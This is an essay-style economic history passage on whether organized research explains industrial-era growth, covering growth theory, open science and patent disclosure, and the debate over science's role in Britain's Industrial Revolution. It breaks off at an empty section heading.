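# Organized research as the source of industrial-era growth

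## Growth modes and the claim about research

Organized research is the work of trained people whom lasting institutions pay to discover and invent, such as university professors, engineers in company laboratories and the staff of government institutes. Few such jobs existed in 1800, and there are now millions. Over the same two centuries, output per person in the richest countries has kept rising, for longer than it had anywhere before. Many economists and historians attribute this growth, in one sense or another, to invention becoming an occupation. Whether they are right matters in practice in 2026, because AI systems now do a growing share of research.

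### Growth modes and doubling times

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate, set by one dominant way of producing growth. The economist Robin Hanson developed the idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where he fitted a model of several modes to estimates of world output since two million B.C. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he gave rounded doubling times for the human economy of about 250,000 years among foragers, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. The foraging and farming figures are estimates of how fast the population doubled, because most people lived near subsistence and extra output almost always led to more people rather than higher incomes.

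Very few inventions start a new growth mode. Hanson counts fire, writing, plastics and computers among the great innovations that did not change the growth rate of their era.

Some researchers do not divide history this way. David Roodman, in an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes one long acceleration in which the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. If he is right, industrial-era growth may have needed no special cause. A larger population would have found more ideas, as larger populations always had.

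The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double. For modest growth rates, it is about 70 divided by the percentage growth per year, so a quantity growing 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. Dividing 70 by the doubling time gives the growth rate, so an economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 4.7 percent a year. The farmers' doubling time of 900 years means growth of less than a tenth of a percent a year, too little for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Small differences in the rate build up over time. Over 150 years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies a quantity by about 20, and growth of 4.7 percent multiplies it by about 1,000.

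### World output and frontier growth

The 4.7 percent rate is growth in total world output, while the 2 percent rate is growth in output per person. Total output grows at roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. If population grows 1.5 percent a year and output per person grows 2 percent, total output grows about 3.5 percent a year and doubles in 20 years, while output per person takes 35 years to double.

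The 2 percent is frontier growth, which is growth of output per person in the technologically leading countries, which cannot grow by copying others. The United States is the usual example. The economist Charles Jones, whose work on ideas and growth underlies much of this debate, writes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023) that US growth has been "surprisingly stable" at 2 percent a year for 150 years. Poorer countries can grow faster by adopting technology already in use elsewhere. Economists call this catch-up growth.

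World output has lately grown more slowly than the 15-year figure implies. By Roodman's numbers, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace, output would double in about 23 years. Hou Xintong (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the forecast is 2.1 percent for advanced economies and 3.7 percent for emerging and developing ones.

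Anyone who credits growth to research has to specify which growth they mean, because new research can directly explain only growth at the frontier. The rest of the world's growth comes from rising population and from catch-up, although catch-up depends on technology that someone had to invent first.

Economists also try to separate growth that comes from better technology from growth that comes from more work and more machines. They usually use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Suppose that in one year output grows 3 percent, hours worked grow 1 percent and the capital stock grows 3 percent, and that labor earns two thirds of income and capital one third. The additional inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of growth (two thirds of 1, plus one third of 3), and the remaining 1.3 points or so are growth in total factor productivity.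 Output per hour is a simpler measure, but it would also rise if workers only got more equipment.

The remainder is a loose measure of technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, says the remainder also comes from better management, economies of scale, gains in efficiency, and the movement of resources to more productive uses. A country can therefore raise its total factor productivity for years without any research of its own, so a rise does not by itself prove that laboratories contributed.

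### Why ideas can keep growth going

Until recently, millions of children in poor countries died of diarrhea, many because their parents withheld fluids and they became dehydrated. Oral rehydration therapy treats this with a little sugar and a few cheap salts and minerals, dissolved in water in the right proportions. Each packet of salts can treat only one child, but the recipe can be used to treat any number at the same time. Similarly, adding one computer to an economy makes one worker more productive, while adding the first spreadsheet program can benefit every worker with a computer.

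The example is a favorite of the economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on ideas and growth. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, sets out the argument Romer built on this property, which economists call nonrivalry. Output is Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is everything that only one user can have at a time, such as workers, machines, land and materials. Doubling X doubles output, because a second, identical factory will produce as much as the first, and its owner does not have to invent the product again. If A doubles as well, output more than doubles.

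When a country tries to raise living standards by accumulating machines, it has to divide them among its workers, and each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that this kind of growth cannot last by itself. Ideas do not have to be divided, so output per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the number per worker. That stock can keep rising as long as people keep finding new ones.

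In practice, patents can restrict who may use an idea, and societies can forget one, as happened with Roman concrete. The argument from nonrivalry also gives only limited support to the claim about research, because every useful idea is nonrival, whether it came from a weaver or a chemist. The argument implies that lasting growth needs a steady supply of new ideas, which makes research a candidate for the source, but it does not show how much of that supply comes from people whose job is to find ideas. Hanson, for one, holds that most of the small improvements that add up to growth come from hands-on builders and users, not from research laboratories. Economists model the supply with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the ideas already known, but they disagree about its form.

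### Whitehead's method and Kuznets's epoch

The best-known wording of the claim comes from *Science and the Modern World* (1925), a book of lectures by Alfred North Whitehead, a mathematician who had become a professor of philosophy at Harvard. In the chapter "The Nineteenth Century", he wrote that the century's greatest invention was "the invention of the method of invention". He reached this conclusion by comparing the steam engine with writing, which he considered the greater invention. Writing took on the order of a thousand years to develop, and afterwards nobody was waiting for the next advance. The steam engine took about a hundred, and by then people expected change and pursued it deliberately. Whitehead thought that to understand the age, one could ignore the railways and synthetic dyes and look only at the method.

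In a much less quoted remark a few sentences later, Whitehead called it a great mistake to think that a scientific idea is already an invention, ready to use. He wrote that "an intense period of imaginative design" lies between the idea and the product. Part of the new method was learning to cross that gap by "disciplined attack upon one difficulty after another", and the other part was training people to do it. He credited the training to Germany, whose technical schools and universities had replaced amateurs with professionals and no longer had to wait for an occasional genius.

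The economic historians Mowery and Rosenberg (2000), in *Twentieth-Century Technological Change*, open their account of American technology with both remarks. They date the real institutionalization of invention to the twentieth century, later than Whitehead's sentence suggests, and stress that new products needed a great deal of refinement before they had much economic effect. A count of scientific discoveries therefore leaves out most of the work that Whitehead described, and a discovery may not affect output until decades later.

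Whitehead offered no evidence about growth rates, and his own chronology fits poorly with the boldest reading of his sentence. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution began in England, through the energy of a prosperous middle class, and he credited the Germans with explicitly working out the method. In *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* (2020), the economic historian Joel Mokyr instead credits the Industrial Revolution itself with inventing the method of invention. But he also stresses the skilled artisans who could build what inventors designed, and who learned their trade through apprenticeship when engineering schools were rare. A method of invention that includes these artisans is much broader than organized research.

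Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in the measurement of national income, put the claim in economic terms. According to a review of his 1966 book *Modern Economic Growth*, he saw the application of scientific knowledge to problems of production as the feature that distinguished the modern period. He developed the point in his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth: Findings and Reflections* (1971), where he defined an epochal innovation as a breakthrough in knowledge that drives growth over a long period and across a substantial part of the world. He argued that output, productivity and the structure of the economy had all changed so much faster since the late eighteenth century than before that some new source of growth must have appeared. One could argue, he said, that this source was modern science as the basis of technology.

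Kuznets inferred the likely cause of the change from its size and timing, but he hedged the inference. Technology was necessary for growth but not sufficient, because societies also had to reorganize to use it. Large steam-powered and electrical plants, for instance, did not fit with family enterprise, illiteracy or slavery. Nearly all the countries that industrialized had already been ahead of the rest of the world, so older trends contributed to their success. He also saw causation running in both directions between research and growth. Mass use of new technology creates the surplus that pays for research, and it also gives scientists better instruments and new data. Rich countries would therefore have many laboratories even if laboratories did little for growth, so a simple correlation between research and income is weak evidence for any theory.

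### Three versions of the claim

Writers who trace growth to research may mean that organized research started industrial growth, that it sustains that growth, or that it determines how fast growth occurs. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Research may have played no part in the cotton mills of 1790 and still have been indispensable to growth by 1950. It may also be indispensable without determining the speed of growth, if that speed is limited by the kind of social adjustment Kuznets described.

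The start of industrial-era growth is fairly well dated. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which draws on a large database of historical incomes, there were pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only after that year. The claim that research started this growth gains support if research institutions were already at work in the places and trades that grew first, and if the important inventors depended on training or findings from those institutions. It loses support if the inventors were mostly craftsmen and businessmen without such ties, or if paid research became common only once growth was well under way. The result depends heavily on what counts as organized research. The scientific societies of the 1660s were lasting institutions, but few of their members earned a living from research, so the definition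 used here treats them as forerunners.

**Research sustains growth.** On this version, growth would have faded without organized research, whatever had started it. Mokyr's general argument for this is that trade, specialization and capital accumulation all run into sharply diminishing returns, and that only the expansion of useful knowledge can support continuous growth. Showing that this knowledge had to come from organized research takes more evidence. The best evidence would be cases where research spending rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as a war, and productivity in the affected industries moved the same way some years later. Histories that trace major products back to particular laboratories would also help. The claim would be doubtful if industries with hardly any research improved just as fast through practice and tinkering, or if deep cuts to research had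 no visible effect even after a long delay.

**Research sets the speed of growth.** This is the most demanding version of the claim. Jones makes it precise in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), where the long-run growth rate equals the degree of increasing returns (how strongly additional ideas and inputs together raise output) multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. On this theory, a research workforce of constant size, however large, would produce growth that slowly died away. A cruder form of the claim holds that more researchers mean faster growth.

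If the number of researchers rises many times over while frontier growth stays at 2 percent, the crude form is wrong, but Jones's form is still consistent with the evidence. His form would be in doubt if the growth of research effort slowed for several decades and frontier growth did not, even after economists allowed for temporary boosts from other sources. Jones estimates that such boosts, from rising education, better allocation of workers and a growing share of resources in research, have kept US growth well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years.

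The steadiness of American growth is hard to interpret for the same reason. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that electric light, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet apparently all failed to change the long-run growth rate, even though many such inventions also made research more productive. Perhaps the pace of growth depends on something other than technology. Or perhaps, as the post suggests, it took all those inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. Which reading is right affects what to expect from automated research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects most of the gain to be delayed by weak links, the tasks that limit total output however well people or machines do the others.

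## Open science and patents since the 1660s

Any number of people can use an idea at once, but only if they can find out about it. In medieval Europe, people with valuable knowledge usually had reasons to keep it secret. Guilds often compelled craftsmen to guard their recipes, merchants hid new trade routes, and alchemists thought it dangerous to let ordinary people learn secrets that gave power over nature. A discovery could be lost when the discoverer died, and somebody else would have to make it again. Open science and patent disclosure gradually changed this. Scientists who practice open science publish their findings at once in exchange for credit, while patent disclosure requires inventors to describe their inventions publicly in exchange for a temporary monopoly.

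### Patrons, academies and the first journal

The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, is the oldest surviving scientific society. Its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started the journal *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. The journal gave authors a dated public record of their findings, which helped settle who had been first, and readers could try the experiments themselves. The French minister Colbert set up a royal academy of sciences in 1666. By 1793, another 70 official bodies modelled on these two had appeared.

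In *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’* (2001), the economic historian Paul David argues that openness was older than these academies. Europeans founded about 2,500 known learned societies between 1500 and 1800. At least 700 of them date from the sixteenth century, and most had interests much wider than science. David traces open science to the courts of kings and nobles, who kept scholars for two reasons. Some scholars solved practical problems, such as how to drain land or aim a cannon, and a ruler might well want to keep the solutions secret. Others brought prestige, which required publicity. Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family and urged the Grand Duke of Tuscany to give other rulers telescopes so that they could see the moons.

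During the sixteenth century the study of nature became more mathematical, and few patrons could tell a good mathematician from a fraud. Sponsoring a fraud was embarrassing, so patrons increasingly relied on the opinions of other mathematicians. Scholars who wanted a post therefore had to impress their peers. They announced new results in letters, set one another public problems and held open contests.

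Competition among courts strengthened the habit. A single patron rarely paid enough for a secure living, so scholars looked for several, which required a wide reputation. Rulers also wanted their scholars to be more famous than their neighbors', which gave scholars some bargaining power. David attributes this rivalry to the political fragmentation left by feudalism in western Europe, and he contrasts it with imperial China, which had the talent but only one center of power. His evidence is economic reasoning and well-chosen examples, and one comparison with China cannot establish much. But the theory explains why rulers would pay for knowledge that their rivals could read for free.

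### Merton's norms and the race to be first

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described the unwritten rules of academic science. Later writers summarize them with the acronym CUDOS:

- Communalism means that findings belong to everyone, and that scientists give up ownership of them in exchange for recognition.
- Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever made it.
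- Disinterestedness means that scientists should not let personal gain affect their results.
- Originality means that credit goes to new contributions.
- Skepticism means that the community tests every claim, and that nobody should take this as an insult.

Scientists profess these norms but, as David points out, do not always follow them. It is still puzzling that they follow them at all, since a secret discovery can be worth a lot of money. The economist Partha Dasgupta worked with David on this question, beginning with *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David 1985). Their answer is the rule of priority, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and the second gets little or none. A scientist who keeps a result secret gets no credit for it and risks somebody else announcing it first, so scientists have a reason to publish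 quickly. Credit also does not shrink when other people use the finding, as a monopolist's profit would. Self-interest therefore leads scientists to disclose their results, and others can check them, build on them, or stop working on problems already solved.

The rule gives people little reason to repeat an experiment, because the second person to get a result receives hardly any credit, and it gives them a reason to hide unfinished work from competitors. It also provides no income, since scientists cannot charge the people who use their findings. Dasgupta and David conclude that open science will always need subsidies.

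On their account, science and technology differ mainly in their rewards rather than their methods, since a chemist may do the same work in a university and in a company. Technologists earn money from knowledge that others cannot use. Mokyr (2008), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation*, considers this contrast exaggerated, at least for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Many people who added to technical knowledge then also wanted recognition and did not expect payment in proportion to the value of their work. Mokyr puts more weight on access costs, meaning the effort and expense of finding knowledge that somebody else already has. In *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment* (2024), he describes lowering these costs as half of the program of Francis Bacon's Enlightenment followers. They wanted to classify what people knew as well as publish it.

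### The patent bargain

From the fourteenth century to the early eighteenth, European rulers used patents mainly to attract craftsmen who brought a technique from abroad. The newcomer had to train local apprentices, and the patent gave him a monopoly that protected him from their competition for some years. He taught the technique in person and did not have to write it down.

In Britain, a written description called the specification first became a condition of a patent in 1711, and the condition was routine by the mid-1730s. In *Liardet v. Johnson* (1778), the judge Lord Mansfield told the jury that the specification had to be good enough for others in the trade to make the invention once the patent had expired. American law today similarly requires a patent to describe the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it.

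A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention. The monopoly lets inventors recover the cost of their research, which they could not do if competitors copied the invention immediately. The description lets other inventors learn from the work and may also save them from repeating it. In 1974 the US Supreme Court described 17 years of exclusive use, then the patent term, as the high price that the government pays for this disclosure. But until the patent expires, other inventors need permission to use what the description teaches them. Whether patents speed up invention overall depends on how much inventors learn from reading them, how much the monopoly holds them back, and how many inventions would not exist without it.

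There were few patents to read during the early Industrial Revolution. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn about patents and innovation from the past?* puts the number of English patents at about seven a year until the 1750s and about 500 a year by the 1840s. Applicants had to go through several offices and pay fees of more than ten times a laborer's annual wage. In 1850 a British patent cost about £375 and an American one about £13. Parliament simplified the system and cut the fees in 1852, and applications rose into the thousands, although British inventiveness could not have increased that much in a year.

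### A public good or a contribution good

The usual case for patents and research subsidies starts from the idea that research is a public good, meaning that its findings are nonrival and hard to keep others from using. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that private firms will therefore do too little research, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

Kealey and Ricketts, in *The Contribution Good as the Foundation of the Industrial Revolution*, agree that findings are nonrival but deny that everyone can use them freely. Much knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues studied 48 products that New England firms had copied and found that copying cost on average 65 percent as much as the original innovation, because the copiers had to rediscover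 what the innovators had learned. Companies also need their own researchers to understand others' research. Kealey and Ricketts therefore call research a contribution good, which any number of people can use, but only if they have contributed to it.

In their model, each researcher bears a cost c and receives a benefit H(n), which rises with the number of active researchers, n, because each has more results to draw on. If ten people share one idea each, for example, each of them can try 1,023 different selections of those ideas. Research is not worthwhile until n passes a critical value n*, above which H(n) exceeds c. Each newcomer then makes research more worthwhile for everyone else, so the community keeps growing without outside help. People hold back from contributing to a public good because they hope others will provide it, but they hold back from a contribution good because they doubt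 that enough others will join. Scientific societies can solve this second problem by bringing researchers together.

Kealey and Ricketts support this with the way early societies treated their members. If the societies had existed to stop free riding, they would probably have expelled people who took more than they gave, but they rarely did. The Lunar Society, a club of scientists and manufacturers around Birmingham, did not expel Erasmus Darwin when he falsely claimed credit for a medical discovery by a fellow member, William Withering.

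The model is hard to test as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution because it includes no estimate of n* and no exact date for when Britain passed it. Its figure of a fiftyfold acceleration in growth comes from comparing the growth of world population before 1500 with the later growth of output per person in leading countries. A copier who pays 65 percent of the original cost also still saves about a third, and people who buy better and cheaper goods benefit without having done any research. Two of the model's implications are easier to check. Active researchers should gain the most from access to other people's work, and companies should do more research when their competitors have to reveal more.

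### Losing access to other people's research

Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured these delays from the stamps that librarians put on each issue. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

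Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals and lists of all the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from enemy countries fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of work from the scientists' own countries. Scientists apparently did not know about the new enemy papers. They do not seem to have acted out of spite, because they went on citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before.

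Iaria and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing fields that had depended on foreign research with fields that had not. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on the best work from the enemy camp, and American biologists on work from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. In absolute terms, the output of the more productive half of scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of the other half. This fits the first implication of the contribution good, although productive scientists also had more output to lose.

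Losing access to research also affected technology. Iaria and colleagues searched 2.5 million US patents for words that scientists had introduced in their paper titles, such as "magnetron", which appears 9,638 times. Scientists who had lost access to the research they relied on introduced fewer new words that later appeared in patents. War disrupted science in many other ways, but the results on scientific output hold in comparisons between scientists of the same camp and field, and in comparisons that exclude chemists, who did the most work on weapons. Scientists lost access to journals and meetings at the same time, so it is harder to tell which loss mattered.

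During the Second World War, the US government itself hid inventions. From July 1940, the Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and it then withheld their patents as well. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) counts more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 wartime applications, for inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of the orders at once in November 1945, so an invention could have been secret for as long as five years or for less than one, depending on when its order was issued.

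Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading. Gross asked whether the gap in later citations between secret patents and others of the same type and year depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. Among companies outside the government's wartime research program, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer. Gross found no effect for companies inside the program, which could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

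The loss was temporary. Patents that had been secret for a long time received fewer citations from inventions of three or four years later, but not from later ones, so inventors seem to have caught up. Products were also delayed. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946 but about as common as others by 1949. The secrecy orders also deprived companies of their monopoly and often of their sales, so the effect of publication alone is probably smaller.

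### Gaining access to patents

Some legal scholars doubt that publishing patents has much effect. Patent lawyers have good reason to describe an invention as vaguely as the patent office will accept. Many inventors avoid reading patents, because a company that infringes a patent it knew about is more likely to be liable for "willful infringement". Much of the information in patents is also available elsewhere.

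Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, tested this with American libraries. Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full collection of US patents had to go to Washington or to a designated library. There were 20 such libraries in 1975, and the Patent Office then set out to have at least one in every state, a goal it reached in 1997. They compared the areas around the new patent libraries with areas around similar libraries in the same state that held other government documents. Before the patents arrived, the two groups had similar patenting rates. Afterwards, inventors within 15 miles of a patent library produced between 8 and 20 percent more patents, with a preferred estimate of 18 percent. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, about as far as people would commute.

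Libraries had to apply for the collection, so librarians might have done so where they expected a boom in invention, but this would explain the additional patents only if they had predicted the boom's timing very precisely and in the right industries. Most of the technical words in these patents that were new to the area were already in use elsewhere in the country, which suggests that inventors were picking up ideas from the collection. Furman and colleagues (2018) report in an earlier version of the paper that the advantage disappeared when the internet arrived.

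The skeptics are still partly right, because the effect was weaker outside chemistry. A chemical patent usually has to identify a specific substance or process, and how much inventors learn from a patent seems to depend on how precisely words and formulas can describe its subject.

A change in American law provides a larger test. Before the change, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Congress required applications filed on or after November 29, 2000 to be published 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, collected 316,563 US applications from before and after the change and matched each one with the European application for the same invention. European offices had always published after 18 months, so the European application shows what would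 have happened to the same invention without the new law.

Over the following ten years, US patents under the new rule received 14.7 percent more citations, and the first citations came about a quarter sooner. Nearly identical inventions became less common, and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests they wasted less effort on things somebody else had already invented. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* shows that in biomedicine, companies also licensed inventions about ten months earlier.

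Hegde and colleagues found that after the law took effect, companies in fields where patents had previously taken longest to appear, and where the law therefore revealed the most, increased their research spending relative to others. Publication 16 months earlier was associated with 4 percent more spending. Opponents had expected the law to discourage inventors, and 26 Nobel laureates had written to the Senate against it. The increase is what the contribution good would lead one to expect, but the test was mild because companies kept their monopolies and could still keep an application secret until grant if they gave up patent protection abroad.

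### When exclusive rights slow later invention

Earlier publication lets inventors read about an invention sooner but leaves the monopoly in place. To measure the effect of the monopoly itself, economists have studied cases in which it ended after the invention was already public. In 1956, the Bell System, which ran most American telephones, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found that later invention based on these patents increased for many years, but only outside telecommunications. Within that industry, Bell still controlled the market for equipment, so a free license was of little use to a competitor. After the First World War, the US government similarly let American companies use German patents. Iaria and colleagues cite research by Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena, which found that American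 inventors patented more in the 1930s as a result.

The economist Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera charged for access to its data and restricted their use until the public project had sequenced the same genes and released the results. Williams estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on the genes by 20 to 30 percent. Celera imposed the restrictions by contract rather than by patent, and when Williams and Bhaven Sampat later examined gene patents, they found no important effect on later work. The terms on which an owner allows access may matter more than whether the owner has an exclusive right.

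In the Bell and German cases, the government weakened existing patents, which could not discourage the research that had led to them. If inventors expected this to happen regularly, they might invent less or keep more secrets. It is much less clear how many inventions depend on the prospect of a monopoly. The economist Fritz Machlup told the US Senate in 1958 that, given what was then known, it would be irresponsible either to introduce a patent system or to abolish one.

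Nineteenth-century inventors often did without patents. According to Economics Observatory, only 12 percent of the nearly 14,000 innovations at the 1851 Great Exhibition in London were patented. Patents were more common for machinery, because anyone could take a machine apart and copy it. Brewers, potters and chemical manufacturers mostly preferred secrecy, since a competitor could not work out a glaze, for example, from the finished pot and had to find it by expensive experiments. Others, such as blast-furnace operators in the north of England, published their best designs on the understanding that their competitors would do the same.

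Switzerland had no patent system until 1888, and the Netherlands abolished its system in 1869 and restored it only in 1912. Both countries still industrialized, but at the international exhibitions, Swiss inventors tended to show chemicals and Dutch inventors food products such as margarine, which were easy to make in secret. Inventors without patents still had plenty to work on, but they favored the kinds of inventions that others could learn the least from.

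## Growth before the laboratory, 1760–1850

In 1760, nobody in Britain could earn an engineering degree or a research doctorate, and no British company ran a research laboratory. By 1850, Britain led the world in industry. Early industrial Britain is therefore the hardest case for the claim that organized research started industrial growth. If the claim is true, the research must have taken some form that existed during those ninety years.

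### Slow growth that lasted

British growth in this period was slow by later standards. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per person grew 0.13 percent a year between 1086 and 1700 and 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870. At 0.48 percent a year, output per person takes about 146 years to double, more than four times as long as at the modern frontier rate.

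Total factor productivity also grew slowly. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) estimates that it grew 0.19 percent a year from 1801 to 1830, compared with 2.44 percent from 1950 to 1973. Around 1980, the accepted figure for 1801 to 1830 was higher, at 1.3 percent, mainly because the output estimates behind it used an unsuitable price index. The new machines affected only a small part of the economy. Crafts estimates that steam power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830.

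Output per person grew slightly faster after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century than in the first half of the nineteenth. But the population was falling in both earlier periods, so each remaining person had more land and equipment to work with. In the nineteenth century, output per person rose while the population grew rapidly. Broadberry adds that years of shrinking output per person became rarer and milder after 1700. Since growth was not especially fast, the thing to explain is why it continued.

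### The Industrial Enlightenment

In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), Joel Mokyr asks why the Industrial Revolution "did not fizzle out" as earlier bursts of invention had. Europeans had already adopted the heavy plough, the windmill and the printing press, yet incomes in England and Sweden hardly rose between 1300 and 1700, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025).

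Mokyr's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge consists of techniques, such as a recipe for making steel or the design of a pump. Propositional knowledge consists of facts and regularities about nature, including why a technique works. People can find a technique by luck and use it for centuries without understanding it, but then they have little idea how to improve it or where else it might work. Lucky improvements also become harder to find once people have made the obvious ones. Without some knowledge of nature, inventors also waste years on impossible projects, such as perpetual motion machines.

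Before the eighteenth century, the people who studied nature had little contact with the people who made things. Mokyr calls the movement that brought them together the Industrial Enlightenment. Its supporters collected and explained craftsmen's practices and tried to make natural philosophy useful in workshops. In the *Encyclopédie*, Denis Diderot wrote that it was hard to make much progress in a craft without theory, and hard to understand the theory without knowing the craft. Once the two groups exchanged knowledge, better explanations could lead to better techniques, which raised new questions for natural philosophers. Studies of air pressure and vacuums, for example, helped engineers improve the steam engine.

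In 1999, Mokyr thought this movement explained the timing of the Industrial Revolution and perhaps why it happened in western Europe, but not why it happened in Britain rather than France or the Netherlands. He attributes Britain's lead to its skilled artisans and engineers and its relative openness to change. People whose trades were threatened by new machines could bargain in Parliament but had fewer ways to block the machines altogether.

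The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Mokyr half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites of sustained growth through technological progress (*Press release*, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their mathematical theory of creative destruction, in which new products drive out old ones. Mokyr worked mainly from historical sources. These can show that an explanation helped in a particular case, but it is much harder to use them to estimate how much of Britain's growth depended on such explanations.

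### How much science the inventors used

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey agrees with Mokyr that new ideas made Britain rich, but she denies that the ideas came from science. In *Science, Bourgeois Dignity, and the Industrial Revolution* (2009), she points out that China and the Islamic world were long ahead of Europe in science but did not industrialize. Britain led in technology without leading in science, and Newton's mechanics had almost no direct use in industry until the late nineteenth century. She attributes Britain's growth to a new respect and freedom for merchants, manufacturers and inventors.

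McCloskey also compares growth before and after industry made much use of science. British income per person rose by a factor of 2.63 between 1820 and 1900, or about 1.2 percent a year, and by a factor of 2.88 between 1900 and 1980, or about 1.3 percent a year. Nearly half of the growth over the whole period therefore came before what she considers the age of science.

The comparison with China is a serious problem for the claim that science was sufficient. Britain's modest rank within European science matters less, because British manufacturers could also use French and German discoveries. The growth figures can also be interpreted differently, since science may have kept growth from slowing if older sources of improvement were running out by 1900.

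Both sides use steel as an example. In the Nobel Prize account, advances in steelmaking came from the discovery that oxygen reduces the carbon in molten pig iron. McCloskey thinks Henry Bessemer's process for making cheap steel came largely from practical tinkering. She adds that nobody fully understood the chemistry of the blast furnace until well into the twentieth century, although the cost of iron and steel had been falling for a century.

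In *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?*, Ó Gráda (2014) looks instead at who the inventors were. He is responding to the historian Margaret Jacob, who argues that England industrialized early because its people had a more enlightened attitude to science than people on the continent. Some of his best evidence comes from a study by Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr himself of 759 "tweakers and implementers", who improved other people's inventions. Fewer than a quarter had any schooling beyond an apprenticeship, and only one in seven belonged to a learned society. Science looks more important among famous inventors. About half of the 80 in Robert Allen's database had connections to the Enlightenment.

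Ó Gráda also doubts that the societies taught many people. The Lunar Society had only about a dozen members, met rarely and excluded even the most gifted employees of its members Matthew Boulton and James Watt. Mechanics' institutes offered science classes to working men, but they spread in the 1820s, too late for the crucial decades after 1785. Ó Gráda suspects that industrial spies passed on more useful knowledge than the learned societies did.

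His case is strongest for textiles, which made up about half of Britain's industrial output in the eighteenth century. In 1771, Richard Arkwright and Jedediah Strutt looked for clockmakers, a smith and wood turners for their water-powered cotton mill at Cromford. Before 1800, only 2 of the 124 tweakers in textiles joined the Royal Society, compared with 31 of 73 instrument makers. According to estimates by Gregory Clark and others that Ó Gráda cites, textiles contributed at least a quarter of measured productivity growth between the 1780s and the 1860s, and textiles and agriculture together may have contributed more than half. Much of the early growth therefore came from industries in which science played little part.

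Mokyr had already answered an earlier version of this objection from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that the Industrial Revolution "had been achieved without scientific aid". Mokyr replied that formal science is only a small part of what people know about nature. Useful knowledge also includes the strength of different woods, the behavior of levers and the effects of heat on metals. People can use a technique without understanding it, as long as they can consult someone who does. The sociologist Jack Goldstone similarly stresses the combination of experimental science with craftsmen who knew the basic principles of mechanics.

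The wider definition answers Polanyi, but it makes Mokyr's theory harder to test, because almost every invention uses some knowledge of materials or motion. It also makes the theory less relevant to organized research, since carpenters learned about wood by working with it. Neither side of this debate attributes the first cotton mills to paid researchers.

### The first professional inventors

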